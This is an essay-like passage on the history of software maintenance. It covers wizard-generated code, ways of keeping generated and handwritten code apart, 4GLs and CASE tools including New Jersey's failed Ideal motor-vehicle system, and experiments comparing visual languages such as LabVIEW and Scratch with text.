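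AppWizard met only the second of the three conditions for ignoring generated code, since the same answers reliably gave the same code. It failed the first because programmers had to edit the output to make the program do anything useful. It failed the third because a fault showed up as an error at some line of C++, not as a problem with an answer the programmer had given the wizard. Programmers can ignore the inside of a good library because they never edit it and it usually reports errors in terms of the requests they made. Hunt and Thomas were therefore right that wizard code is different from library code.

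Their rule is stricter than it needs to be. An AppWizard file begins with a long, meaningless name that stops the compiler from reading the file twice, and a programmer who never learns this will probably come to no harm. Ruth can leave the menus alone for years. She needs to understand only the lines she will have to change and whatever they affect. She cannot know in advance which lines these will be, and that is the best argument for reading all of them. In *Candy from strangers*, Ned Batchelder (2003) proposed a reasonable compromise in which programmers need not understand every generated line but should know what the wizard does well and whether their problem is of that kind.

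Some contributors to C2 Wiki had seen people struggle with wizard-generated code they did not understand. One had often been called in to help someone who had pressed buttons in a Microsoft tool and had no idea how to start looking for a fault. Another described IBM customers who had used wizards to write code for connecting to other systems, and who could not carry that code over when IBM adopted a different standard. The defender of wizards answered, fairly, that code written by hand for the old standard might not have carried over either. Consultants mostly see the projects that go wrong, and nobody in the debate had counted the projects that went well.

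Naur's argument suggests another reason why wizard code is hard to change, even for a careful reader. Somebody at Microsoft knew why AppWizard's code was structured the way it was. The programmer who pressed Finish received the code without that knowledge, much as group B received group A's compiler, but usually with less documentation and nobody to ask.

### Keeping generated and handwritten code apart

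If hand edits make it unsafe to run a generator again, one solution is to keep them where it won't overwrite them. John Vlissides and Andrei Alexandrescu (2000), in *Pattern Hatching*, called the overwriting of hand edits the "round-trip problem" and noted that it is mainly a maintenance issue, because it appears only when somebody needs to regenerate the code. They thought all the existing remedies had drawbacks that could make generation more trouble than it was worth. Three of those remedies still matter.

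**Protected regions** are parts of a file marked off by special comments. Visual C++ had a second tool, ClassWizard, which programmers used throughout a project, for instance to connect a new menu item to the code it should run. Microsoft's *ClassWizard* explains that the tool put special comments around the sections it edited and never changed existing code outside them, though it added some new code elsewhere, such as empty functions for the programmer to fill in. Other generators do the opposite and rewrite the whole file except for the marked regions that the programmer has filled in.

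Markers are a weak safeguard because they are only comments, which the C++ compiler ignores. AppWizard's files contained the warning "DO NOT EDIT", but nothing enforced it. Microsoft cautioned that ClassWizard might not be able to edit entries that programmers had typed in themselves. If programmers deleted the markers, the tool could no longer work on that part of the program. Markers also don't keep the code they protect correct. If Ruth's rule is in a protected region but refers to a field that the generator renames on its next run, the rule will be preserved but stop working.

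**Generation gap** is a design that Vlissides described in his 1998 book *Pattern Hatching*. It relies on classes, the units into which languages such as C++ divide a program. A class groups data with the operations on it, and a programmer can define a subclass that inherits all of this and adds or replaces operations. The generator writes one class, the programmer writes a subclass of it in a separate file, and the rest of the program uses the subclass. Martin Fowler writes in *Generation Gap* that nobody should ever edit the generated class, so it is always safe to regenerate it.

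In the club's program, the generated class might be called MemberFormBase and Ruth's subclass MemberForm. She can now add a field without losing anything, provided her changes fit between whole operations. But suppose one generated operation both checks a member's details and stores them, and her rule about parents has to run between the two steps. A subclass can only replace the whole operation, so she copies it into her own class and inserts the rule. When she later adds the emergency number and regenerates, the new generated operation stores the number, but the program still uses her old copy, which does not. This is the same silent fault that the subclass was meant to prevent. The generator's designer could have avoided it by making checking and storing separate operations.

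The design also doubles the number of classes, as a contributor complained in *Pattern Hatching*, a 2002 discussion on the mailing list of Squeak, a version of the Smalltalk language. The contributor argued that the design is necessary only because tools for drawing screens produce C++ that they cannot run themselves. If programmers could attach behaviour to a button and test it inside the drawing tool, they would not need the extra classes.

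**Partial classes**, which Microsoft added to its language C# in 2005, let programmers split a class over several files, which the compiler joins. Microsoft's tool for designing windows keeps its code in one file and the programmer's in another, so there is no need for a subclass. The compiler rejects the program if both files define the same operation, so Ruth could not have made her stale copy, but she could not have changed the generated operation either. In 2007 Microsoft added partial methods, which let a generator write a call to an operation, such as "before saving", that the programmer may supply or leave out. This works well wherever the generator's designer guessed that someone would want to add code. The Microsoft developer with the troublesome database generator knew about partial classes and still considered the options "very limited".

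That developer saw three options when a generator's code does not quite fit. A team can write awkward code around it, keep adding settings to the generator, or give up and edit the output, which turns a repeated generator into a wizard. The developer also suspected that a library could solve any problem that a generator solves well without hand edits, leaving no generated code at all. Vlissides and Alexandrescu proposed something similar using C++ templates, which make the compiler produce the repetitive code, but they warned that its error messages could be incomprehensible. Templates therefore meet the first condition, because programmers never edit the result, but do badly on the third.

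Rails made a similar trade-off by keeping much of its code in the framework. In *code generation real lesson of rails* (2006), a programmer whose team generated its own database code pointed out that they could read it when something went wrong. In Rails the equivalent was "just kind of magic", which felt lightweight until it caused a problem.

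## Did fourth-generation languages and CASE tools make maintenance cheaper?

Ruth's trouble came from having to edit the code that the wizard generated. Most fourth-generation languages, or 4GLs, leave no such code to edit. The user writes a short description of the result they want, and the system works out the steps. To get a different result later, someone edits the description. This meets the first condition for ignoring generated code, and it should make changes cheap.

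### A report in a few lines

Suppose the firm with the invoicing program wants to know how much its customers owe in each sales region. In SQL, which IBM researchers designed in the 1970s for databases organised as tables, the whole request is:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM invoices
WHERE paid = 'N'
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY region;
```

FOCUS, a 4GL for reports, needs about as much:

```
TABLE FILE INVOICES
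SUM AMOUNT BY REGION
IF PAID EQ 'N'
END
```

A COBOL program that reads an ordinary file has to set out the work step by step:

1. Describe the layout of an invoice record, field by field, and the layout of a printed line.
2. Sort the invoices by region, leaving out the paid ones.
3. Open the sorted file, read the first invoice, remember its region and set a running total to zero.
4. Compare each invoice's region with the remembered one. If they differ, print the total, set it back to zero and remember the new region. Then add the invoice's amount to the total.
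5. After the last invoice, print the total for the last region. Beginners often forget this, and their report lacks one region.
6. Close the files.

Now the sales manager asks for a total for each salesperson within a region. In FOCUS the user adds "BY SALESPERSON". In SQL the user adds one column name in three places. The COBOL programmer needs another sorting key, a second running total and a second remembered value. The program must also restart the salesperson total whenever the region changes, even if the same person sells in both regions.

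4GL users also benefit when someone else changes how the data is structured. A query names only the columns it uses, so adding a column for the customer's email address does not affect it. A COBOL program describes the whole record, so when the record gets longer, every program that reads the file must at least be recompiled.

James Martin, who popularised the term 4GL, devised a test called the Engineer's Problem, which was to give a 6 per cent raise to engineers whose job ratings averaged 7 or better. Nicholas Rawlings, who worked on a 4GL called NOMAD, recalled that Martin had a dozen pages of COBOL for this and a page or two of Mark IV, an older 4GL. Rawlings did it in a single NOMAD statement.

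Leaving out the steps can also make a request harder to write. Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, compared SQL with TABLET, a similar language in which the user sets out the order of the operations. In their two experiments, people wrote the difficult queries better in TABLET. This hardly matters for simple reports, because SQL's advantage over COBOL is so large there, but it suggests caution about using languages like SQL for everything.

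### What the comparisons measured

Vendors wanted customers to use fourth-generation languages (4GLs) for nearly everything. Schussel (1988), in *A Perspective on the Application of Fourth Generation Languages in Computer*, separated packages for queries and reports, which were good at retrieving data but unsuitable for updating it, from languages that programmers might use instead of COBOL. The larger promises concerned the second group. The market-research firm INPUT, in its *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), subtitled "Potential Unrealized", found the claims for 4GLs "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

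Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, ran a small test of the claims by building the same application in COBOL, dBase III and PC/Focus (FOCUS for personal computers). Both 4GL versions were shorter than the COBOL version, but the COBOL version clearly ran faster. It took longer to develop than the dBase III version and less time than the PC/Focus version.

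Sheidler (1988), in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, objected on behalf of Information Builders, the vendor of PC/Focus, that 31 lines were enough for an application that Misra and Jalics had said required a roundabout solution. Misra and Jalics replied that they had tried the 31 lines and the program did not work. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the experiment's set-up and took its conclusion to be that nobody needed 4GLs. Misra and Jalics denied having suggested this, but they refused to accept a tool as a 4GL just because it carried the label.

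An experiment with one application and two tools cannot settle much, but the dispute over the 31 lines does show that a program's length is a poor guide to the effort of getting it right. Neither the experiment nor the replies covered what happened when the application had to change. Harel and McLean (1985), in *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity*, also studied programmers' productivity rather than the cost of maintaining their programs. A 4GL that speeds up writing a program may also speed up later changes, since there is less text to read. But if Naur was right, the reasons behind a program can be as obscure in a short text as in a long one.

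### New Jersey's motor-vehicle system

In 1983 New Jersey hired the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, without competitive bidding, to build a system for its Division of Motor Vehicles. The system would handle driving licences, registrations, traffic violations and related payments, and would cost up to $6.5 million. Price Waterhouse chose to write it in Ideal, a 4GL for programmers. Ideal's vendor, Applied Data Research (ADR) of Princeton, had over 600 customers for it.

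The system went into service in ten stages between January and June 1985. That October, according to the Asbury Park Press' *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985), 1.4 million transactions were waiting for entry and the division was spending $160,000 a month on overtime. The article also reported that a senior state lawyer had called Ideal "grossly inadequate" for the job. Some drivers stopped by the police had valid registrations that did not appear on the computer. The chairman of the Assembly committee investigating the affair, who was also a municipal prosecutor, complained that driving records took six to eight weeks to arrive and that judges were dismissing cases because they did not have them.

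The New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985) contains sworn testimony that explains much of what had gone wrong. John Singel, who advised the project on technical matters for Price Waterhouse, said that the first warning came in the autumn of 1984, when an ADR engineer remarked in a meeting that response times might suffer if the state connected a lot of terminals. The engineer had seen trouble at about 80 terminals, though on a smaller computer. By then Price Waterhouse had finished about half of the programs and started at least another quarter.

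The team tested the system with the division's own staff, who stopped their normal work at three in the afternoon and stayed until eight. After some adjustments, Price Waterhouse thought the results acceptable. In at least one test the system processed nearly as many transactions as the division expected in real use. But Ideal, as Singel put it, had "a tremendous sensitivity to terminal count", much more than to the number of transactions, and the tests reached only about 150 terminals. Robert Meybohm, a manager in the state's computing service, was less impressed. The system had issued licences and registrations correctly, but it had answered very few requests within his office's five-second target.

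The parties disagreed about who had known what. ADR's director of research, Joseph Farrelly, testified that in late 1984 his company had recommended writing the busiest parts in COBOL and the rest in Ideal, and had repeated the advice in a February 1985 letter. Singel said that, apart from the engineer's remark, ADR had not advised Price Waterhouse against Ideal. The division's acting director told the committee that nobody in the division knew of the problem until July. All three had reasons to protect themselves, but nobody disputed that the tests had taken place before the first stage went live.

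Price Waterhouse accepted responsibility for the repair. About 20 of its staff began recoding the overnight programs in COBOL, starting with the two main ones, which updated registrations and titles. The state's computing office built a temporary bridge to the old database so that police enquiries would also find transactions still waiting for entry. The team planned to replace only part of the Ideal code. Singel's rule of thumb was that six overnight programs in a hundred would use 90 per cent of the computer's time. If COBOL made those six five times as fast, the overnight run would take 28 per cent of its original time (the untouched 10 per cent plus a fifth of 90). Rewriting the other 94 could save at most a tenth of the original time.

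Singel wanted to keep the small programs in Ideal because it was "relatively easy to maintain and fairly easy to change". He had some reason to praise Ideal because his firm had chosen it, but he could as easily have blamed it for everything. Farrelly also described mixing two languages as a common technique for large systems. The division would still need people who understood both languages.

The case shows that the three conditions for ignoring generated code are incomplete. Programmers edited only the Ideal text, and the results were correct, but they could not tell from the text that a program would run very slowly once hundreds of clerks signed on. A language that hides the steps also hides how much computing they require. Price Waterhouse could have discovered the problem in 1983 by testing a few sample programs with a realistic number of terminals before writing the rest.

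The demands on the system grew before it worked. During the project, the legislature required the division to issue ownership documents for boats, and Price Waterhouse charged for adding them. Such extras cost nearly $750,000.

### CASE tools

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) started from the diagrams that analysts drew before anyone wrote code. The simpler CASE tools stored these diagrams and checked them for contradictions, and programmers then wrote the code by hand. After a few months of urgent changes to the code, the diagrams no longer described the program. Integrated CASE tools were supposed to prevent this by generating the code from the diagrams.

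Texas Instruments launched one of the most thorough CASE tools, the Information Engineering Facility (IEF), in the late 1980s. It followed information engineering, a method James Martin had promoted, in which a firm describes its data and activities before designing any programs. For an invoicing system, an analyst first drew boxes for customers, invoices and products, with lines between them to show relationships, such as each invoice belonging to one customer. The analyst also listed the facts to record about each of these. Someone then wrote an action diagram for every activity, such as issuing an invoice. This was structured text close to English, with commands to read a customer, create an invoice or repeat a step for each item. Designers laid out the screens and drew the routes between them.

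IEF kept all this in a central store, checked that the parts agreed, and generated the COBOL, the SQL, the screens and the database definition from it. If the firm wanted to record a delivery date, the analyst added it to the invoice once, put it in the relevant screens and action diagrams, and regenerated the affected programs.

This comes close to meeting all three conditions. Programmers edited the model rather than the COBOL, and kept any handwritten routines in separate modules so that regeneration did not overwrite them. They could also follow a test run in the action diagram. The owner could use the same model to generate code in another language for another computer, which turns a large adaptive change into a much smaller one.

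LINC, a 4GL that two New Zealanders wrote while working in Saudi Arabia, offered a similar benefit. It used one specification to generate COBOL programs, a database, a description of the terminal network and the instructions for running the system. Its modern successor also detects changes to the data's structure and generates code to move existing records into the new one.

But an action diagram with its conditions and repetitions is a program in all but name, and somebody still needs a theory of it.

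Sasha Dekleva's survey, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 1992, found no evidence that modern development methods reduced the time spent on maintenance. Systems built with these methods failed less often and needed less emergency repair, and their owners seemed to make larger changes to them as they aged. This fits Lientz and Swanson's view that easier changes attract more requests, but the firms using modern methods may also have been better run in general.

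### Tools that people bought and did not use

Many buyers of CASE tools didn't use them long enough to find out. In a 1992 article on CASE adoption in *IEEE Software*, Chris Kemerer gave often-quoted figures: a year after introduction, 70 per cent of CASE tools were never used, 25 per cent were used by only one group, and 5 per cent were in wide use but not to capacity. Kemerer blamed the learning curve. Staff had to learn a method as well as a tool, so their first project was likely to go more slowly than it would have in COBOL. A manager who judged the tool by that project would drop it before seeing any gain, including the savings in maintenance, which come later still.

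In *Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* (1996), the Finnish researcher Juhani Iivari found that use was higher where managers supported the tools and lower where developers felt free to choose whether to use them. Heavy users reported better productivity and quality. This is weak evidence that the tools worked, because it relies on users' own judgements and people who think a tool useless are unlikely to use it heavily. The study is better evidence that developers did not want the tools, perhaps because filling in a model took effort and mainly benefited whoever maintained the system afterwards.

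Purchases therefore overstate the effect of CASE tools. In New Zealand in the early 1990s, CASE tools and 4GLs were widespread, but so was COBOL, and developers' preferred technique with the new tools was defining screens and reports.

The US Defense Department planned to go much further with I-CASE, a programme to supply one integrated set of tools to the whole department. The GAO reviewed the plan in 1993 and concluded that the department was not ready. Many of its software organisations had no settled way of working, and a tool that enforces a method is of little use to people who do not follow one. A team disciplined enough to benefit from I-CASE would probably have kept its COBOL fairly orderly without it, so it is hard to credit the tools alone for any success.

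### Why SQL outlasted its rivals

SQL is now so common that few people think of it as a 4GL. No single company controlled it, which was an advantage. The American National Standards Institute adopted it in 1986, and competing firms sold databases that accepted it. Their versions differ, so moving software from one database to another takes work, but it can be done, and a programmer who learned SQL at one firm can use it at the next.

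SQL also left most of the program to other languages. A COBOL, C or Java program can send a query to the database and do everything else itself, so firms did not have to risk a whole system on SQL as New Jersey did on Ideal. When a query is slow, the database staff can often add an index, a kind of sorted lookup table, which the database will start using without anyone editing the query. New Jersey could fix its heaviest programs only by rewriting them in another language.

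Report languages and the languages of statistical packages, such as SAS, have lasted for similar reasons. They do a limited job that many people need, and a user who no longer understands a report can usually write a new one instead.

### Owners and their vendors

EDP Analyzer (1975) listed, as one of the hopes for new languages, that they would be quicker to learn, so that good programmers in them would be easier to find than good COBOL programmers. For firms that had built whole systems in a 4GL, the opposite eventually became true. The language took only a few weeks to learn, but few young programmers wanted to learn it, and the people who knew both the language and the firm's system retired.

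The vendors changed too. RAMIS, an early 4GL for reports, came out of a consulting project at a company called Mathematica. One of its creators, Gerald Cohen, left and produced FOCUS, which according to people at a firm that sold RAMIS had "the same bugs and the same misspelled error messages". The aerospace company Martin Marietta bought Mathematica in 1983, and after changes of policy most of the leading designers and salespeople quit. RAMIS then went to On-Line Software and later to Computer Associates. Its customers could at least move to FOCUS because it was so similar, but most 4GLs had no such close substitute.

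IEF passed from Texas Instruments to Sterling Software in 1997, to Computer Associates in 2000 and to Broadcom in 2018, changing its name several times. Organisations still run systems that they generate with it. LINC, which sold to more than 4,000 customers, continues at Unisys under another name. Organisations that use these tools can still change a model and generate the program again, but they have to pay what the one remaining supplier asks and train their own staff. Microsoft stopped developing Visual FoxPro, a popular database language, after 2007 and later ended support. Existing programs did not stop working then, but if a new version of Windows breaks one, its owner cannot expect Microsoft to repair it.

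So the second condition, a dependable translation, has to hold for as long as the program is in use. COBOL owners can change their compiler supplier because several companies have always sold COBOL compilers, but the owner of a 4GL system usually depends on a single translator.

Some generators avoided tying customers to the vendor's own database or language. Tech Monitor described one from Computer Associates that produced ordinary COBOL, Fortran or C with embedded SQL. If such a vendor disappears, the owner still has programs that any COBOL compiler will accept. Other firms have paid for automatic conversion of their 4GL programs into COBOL or Java. In both cases, the owner is left with a large body of code that no person wrote, in a style no programmer would choose, and has to maintain it by hand.

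## Are diagrams easier to understand and change than text?

Visual programming goes further than IEF, whose action diagrams were really text. The user connects boxes or blocks on a screen, and the resulting picture is the program. LabVIEW, a visual language for controlling laboratory instruments that National Instruments released in 1986, translates its diagrams directly into machine code. It marks bad connections on the diagram and lets users watch values move through it while the program runs. LabVIEW therefore meets the three conditions for ignoring generated code about as well as an ordinary compiler does.

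People who program with diagrams still have to understand and change them. Brooks doubted that diagrams would make this easier, and other researchers have run experiments to find out.

### Wires and blocks

Drossbucket's *Hacker News folk wisdom on visual programming* (2021), a collection of programmers' comments from a discussion site, notes that people often argue about visual programming without saying which type they mean. Two types matter most here. In a dataflow language such as LabVIEW, each box performs an operation and wires carry values between boxes. A box runs as soon as all its inputs have arrived, so the wires determine the order in which the boxes run. In a block language such as Scratch, which MIT released for children in 2007, each block is a command labelled with words, and users snap the blocks into stacks that run from top to bottom.

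A LabVIEW program can check a room's temperature every second and turn on a heater when it is below 18 degrees. In the diagram, a box on the left represents the thermometer. A wire runs from it to a small triangle with a "less than" sign, and another wire brings in the number 18. A third wire carries the result, true or false, to a box for the heater. A grey frame around all this makes it repeat, and a timer inside the frame sets the interval.

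In Scratch, a C-shaped "forever" block wraps around the rest of the program. Inside it, an "if, then, else" block holds the comparison "temperature < 18" in its slot, the command to turn the heater on in its upper gap, and the command to turn it off in its lower gap. A "wait 1 seconds" block follows. (Scratch would need an add-on to reach a real thermometer and heater.) The Scratch version is close to an ordinary text program with coloured shapes around the words, while the LabVIEW version looks more like a circuit diagram, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

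### Reading LabVIEW against text

The best-known experiment is a 1991 study by Thomas Green, Marian Petre and Rachel Bellamy. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames, 1997) describes its design and repeats it. The 1991 study presented small sets of decision rules, such as how to cook something depending on whether it is leafy, green, hairy or cold, in four notations. Two were text, one using nested "if" statements and the other listing outcomes with the conditions for each. The other two came from LabVIEW. One used wires and the electronics symbols for "and", "or" and "not". The other used nested boxes that showed either the true case or the false case, and the reader clicked to switch between them.

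Five programmers, each with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW, answered 16 questions and were significantly faster with text than with diagrams. Some questions went from conditions to an outcome (what should the cook do with something leafy, hairy and not green?), and others went from an outcome to conditions (what sort of thing should the cook fry?). Green expected each notation to suit one direction, and to some extent it did, but the difference between text and diagrams was much larger than this effect.

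*When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (Green and Petre, 1992) extended the comparison to electronics designers, who might have been expected to do well with LabVIEW because they read circuit diagrams for a living. According to Whitley and Blackwell's *Visual Programming*, the six designers and five LabVIEW programmers all answered faster, on average, with text, and diagrams took about twice as long.

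When Kiper and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine programmers who hardly knew LabVIEW, the gap was wider. The mean times were 57 and 67 seconds for the two text notations, 107 for the boxes and 193 for the wires. They excluded a tenth programmer, who had great trouble with some of the questions, particularly the diagrams, and whose results would have made diagrams look even worse. Technical staff who did not program for a living were also faster with text, but diagrams slowed them down less.

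The programmers complained that crossing wires were hard to follow. Kiper and colleagues therefore changed the display so that clicking on a condition or an outcome coloured its wires, and tested it on nine other programmers. The mean time for the wire notation fell from 193 to 92 seconds, or to 104 after adjusting for the new group being faster in general. This was still slower than either text notation, but the improvement suggests that much of the original gap came from how the wires were drawn rather than from the use of a diagram.

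All these experiments used small decision rules, which may be what LabVIEW does worst. In a 1997 survey by Whitley and Blackwell, LabVIEW users with more experience of other languages rated it slightly below text for repeating steps and clearly below text for decisions.

### What experts see in a diagram

Green and Petre also watched people answer the questions. Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, in *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*, report that the electronics experts chose a strategy to suit the type of question and kept to it, while the LabVIEW programmers were inconsistent and sometimes changed strategy halfway through a question. The experts also recognised that parts of a diagram placed close together belonged together, which the LabVIEW programmers seemed not to notice.

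Green and Petre called such cues secondary notation, which includes the layout, grouping, colour and names that help a human reader but make no difference to the computer. In the heater program, a careful designer might put the thermometer and its corrections in one cluster and the heater's safety checks in another. LabVIEW would run the program the same way if someone scattered them. In *Why looking isn't always seeing*, Petre (1995) concluded that the choice between pictures and text mattered less than how well a notation supports the conventions that experts expect.

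Text has secondary notation too, such as indentation and blank lines, but programmers learn its conventions early and editing tools apply many of them automatically. The author of a diagram has more freedom, and so more ways to mislead readers. Because of this freedom, people have to learn to read diagrams, so a vendor's promise that anyone can follow a picture is about as doubtful as the hope that managers would read COBOL.

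Whitley (1997), in *Visual Programming Languages and the Empirical Evidence For and Against*, reviewed the research and found a "noteworthy shortage" of evidence, given how active the field was. Most of the studies were small and each tested a different kind of picture, so their disagreement is not surprising. In one, students understood decisions better from flowcharts than from a text outline. In another, professional Fortran programmers did several tasks, including changing a program, and on most of them did at least as well with structured text as with flowcharts.

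The result most favorable to LabVIEW came later, from Whitley, Novick and Fisher (2001), in *Advantages of a Visual Representation for Computer Programming*. They gave 31 computer science students a 90-minute lecture on part of LabVIEW's language and then a 90-minute test. Fifteen students worked with LabVIEW diagrams and 16 with an equivalent text notation. The diagram group was faster and more accurate at finding an error in a program and at working out which operations could run in which order. When tracing values through a program, the two groups were equally accurate, but the diagram group was slower.

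The 2001 result is compatible with Green's. The experiment's text notation described the flow of data, as LabVIEW does, and practical dataflow languages are nearly always visual, so the students weren't comparing LabVIEW with anything like C. They were also new to both notations, whereas Kiper's programmers had years of practice with text. Diagrams seem to help readers see what depends on what, but to hinder them when they must follow a decision step by step. People maintaining a program have to do both. Whitley and colleagues suspected that diagrams would also make programs easier to modify, but they did not test this.

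### Writing a program and changing it later

Visual languages do better in studies of writing new programs. In *Is It Easier To Write Matrix Manipulation Programs Visually Or Textually?*, Pandey and Burnett had people write programs that worked on tables of numbers. Blackwell and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the solutions in Forms/3, a visual research language, were completely correct, compared with 53 per cent in a version of the text language APL and 40 per cent in Pascal. The experiment compared whole languages, so Forms/3 may have done better for reasons other than being visual.

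Ed Baroth and Chris Hartsough of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported a larger gain in 1995. Two teams had the same requirements, the same budget and three months to build a measurement system, one in C and the other in LabVIEW. The LabVIEW team exceeded the requirements, while the C team did not meet them. Baroth and Hartsough also estimated, from over 40 other projects, that text programming took four to ten times as long as LabVIEW or a similar language. They were enthusiasts, and with only one team per language, the effect of the language cannot be separated from that of the people. The result still deserves some weight, because LabVIEW's makers designed it for this kind of work.

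The most useful idea for later changes is viscosity, the amount of work a small change takes. It is one of the "cognitive dimensions" that Green and Petre proposed as a vocabulary for discussing notations. In their 1996 paper, they timed an equivalent edit to the same small program in three languages. It took about one minute in Basic, just over three minutes in Prograph, a general-purpose dataflow language, and about eight and a half minutes in LabVIEW. Most of the extra work in a diagram comes from moving boxes to make room and reconnecting their wires. A single edit cannot give a reliable ratio, and LabVIEW's editor has improved since then, but an eightfold difference is still large enough to matter.

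Suppose the heater program keeps switching the heater on and off when the room is close to 18 degrees. The owner wants the heater to come on below 18, go off above 20, and otherwise stay as it is. In Scratch, the user replaces the "if, then, else" block with two "if" blocks, one for each limit, and the blocks underneath move down automatically. In a text language, the programmer types about two lines.

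In LabVIEW, one solution is to have the heater on if the temperature is below 18, or if the heater was already on and the temperature is not above 20. The user adds another comparison, an "and", an "or", the number 20 and a pair of connectors on the loop's frame that pass the heater's last state to the next round. The user also has to draw at least eight new wires, delete the old wire to the heater and, if the original diagram was compact, move most of it.

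LabVIEW's dataflow diagram takes longer to change than the Scratch version, but it shows more of how the program behaves. A later reader can see from the connectors on the frame that the heater's state now depends on its previous state. Nothing in the Scratch version marks this, so a reader has to realise that a heater which receives no command stays as it was. LabVIEW can now tidy a diagram automatically, which removes some of the labour, but this may separate boxes that the designer grouped for a reason.

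The 227 LabVIEW users who answered Whitley and Blackwell's survey rated it above text for ease of modification, as they did for everything else, and described benefits in design, debugging and maintenance. They were volunteers, some of whom hoped to win prizes from National Instruments, LabVIEW's maker, and those with more LabVIEW experience liked it better. The 88 people who returned a similar questionnaire at a London trade show, nearly all professional programmers, expected visual languages to help only with coding. Most of them had little experience of visual languages, and a quarter named Visual Basic or a similar product, in which programmers write the logic as text. Both groups gave opinions and did not measure how easy programs were to change.

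### Comparing and merging two versions

Programmers who maintain code written as text rely on tools that compare two versions of a file and list the lines that differ. Teams use these lists to review each other's changes and to find out which change caused a fault. If one programmer changes the limit of 18 degrees and another changes the waiting time, the same kind of tool can usually merge their work into one file. A programmer has to combine the changes by hand only where both have changed the same or neighbouring lines.

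Comparing and merging versions works for text because text has an obvious order and is divided into lines. A LabVIEW program is a binary file, so a general-purpose comparison tool can report only that two versions differ. National Instruments supplies its own tools for comparing and merging diagrams, but they must handle changes in layout, which are mostly not a problem in text. If somebody moves twenty boxes to make room for a new one, the diagram changes in twenty-one places, but only the new box changes the program. A tool that lists every moved box makes the new one hard to find, and a tool that ignores movement misses any deliberate regrouping.

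People also find diagrams harder to compare than text. In another part of the 1992 experiment, Green and Petre asked people whether two programs shown side by side were the same. Arab (2017), a student who summarised the paper for a class, reports that people were fastest with two texts and slowest with two diagrams, by a surprisingly large margin. The programs were small sets of rules, whereas a real diagram may fill several screens.

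In the 1997 survey, commercial LabVIEW users asked how a version-control system could show the changes between two versions of a diagram. Blackwell and colleagues remarked that research on visual languages seldom considered such practical questions. A team of ten needs to merge changes every day, while a scientist who works alone on a test rig may never need to. This is one reason visual languages have spread less in large software teams than in laboratories.

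Scratch users can hardly merge changes from different copies of a project. When a child "remixes" someone else's project, Scratch makes a separate copy, and anyone who wants to bring an improvement back to the original has to copy the scripts by hand.

### Duplicated code in Scratch

Scratch's blocks are easy to move, but the projects can still become hard to change. For a 2016 study, Efthimia Aivaloglou and Felienne Hermans collected about 250,000 public Scratch projects. Most were small, and few used procedures, which let a programmer name a sequence of steps and reuse it. Many contained overlong scripts, repeated code, or messages that no part of the program received.

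Scratch's design encourages users to duplicate code. A block that a user defines belongs to one on-screen character, so another character that needs the same behaviour gets a copy. A game with ten ghosts may contain ten copies of the script that moves a ghost. Changing the ghosts' speed then takes ten edits, which is the same technical debt as the tax rate typed in forty places.

Hermans and Aivaloglou also tested whether this matters to children. They divided 61 novice Scratch programmers into three groups and gave each a version of the same program, one well structured, one with duplicated code and one with long scripts. All three groups then did the same tasks. The groups with the badly structured versions made significantly more mistakes but took no longer. Long scripts mainly made the program harder to understand, and duplication made it harder to modify.

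Blocks prevent a child from forgetting a bracket or misspelling a command, but not from structuring a program badly. Nobody will depend on most Scratch projects next year, so a child who learns by making ten similar games loses nothing if all ten are untidy. The repetition becomes a problem when people build lasting applications from blocks or similar parts, as they do on low-code platforms.

### Beginners and laboratories

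The case for blocks is strongest for beginners. David Weintrop and Uri Wilensky (2017) compared two versions of a five-week introductory programming course in a high school, one with blocks and the other with text. Both classes improved, but students in the blocks class learned more and were more interested in taking further courses. Students in the text class were more likely to think that their work resembled what professional programmers do. Both classes then moved to the text language Java, and after ten weeks the researchers found no difference between them.

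Most comparisons since 2020 have also concerned teaching, and they support the earlier results. In a 2021 review of 29 experiments, Yue Hu, Cheng-Huan Chen and Chien-Yuan Su found that block languages improved students' results by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If the Java classes are typical, blocks help beginners in the first weeks, but students who start with text then catch up. This is a good reason to start with blocks, but it doesn't show that a large program would be easier to maintain in them.

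Diagrams are only part of the reason LabVIEW has kept its users. Many engineers already read wiring diagrams, and several in the 1997 survey thought that this had been very important in learning the language. Baroth and Hartsough believed this familiarity also let their customers follow the program and discuss it with the developers. But LabVIEW also comes with a large library of ready-made components, works with the measuring hardware that National Instruments sells, and lets a scientist make a control panel of dials and switches without writing code. Whitley and Blackwell suspected that the library mattered more than the diagrams, but the users rated the graphical language slightly higher, at 5.43 out of 6 compared with 5.29 for the library.

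LabVIEW's weaknesses also matter less in laboratory work. The person who wired the program often still runs the experiment, and so still has a theory of the program in Naur's sense. Many programs control only one test rig, so they can stay small. When the equipment changes, the owner may prefer to build a new program from the library rather than edit the old one, which makes the difficulty of editing less important.

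Diagrams can become hard to understand and change when a program grows or outlasts its authors. In the survey, four of the 40 LabVIEW users whose written comments Whitley and Blackwell analysed said that it was easy to produce messy, cluttered diagrams. The usual remedy is to move a group of boxes into a single box with its own diagram, much as a text programmer moves lines into a procedure. Somebody has to choose sensible groups and name them, and a newcomer must open each box to see what is inside. An owner who decides that text would be easier to maintain has to rewrite the program, because LabVIEW diagrams run only in National Instruments' own software.

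## What happened to the programs that non-programmers built for themselves?

LabVIEW was used mainly by engineers and scientists. The spreadsheet reached far more people, many of whom would never call what they do programming. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979, and Lotus 1-2-3 and later Microsoft's Excel took over its market. A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each of which can hold a number, text or a formula. If cell B2 holds a price and C2 a quantity, the user can type "=B2*C2" into D2 and copy the formula down the column to get a total for every line of an invoice. When someone changes a price, Excel finds and recalculates the formulas that depend on it.

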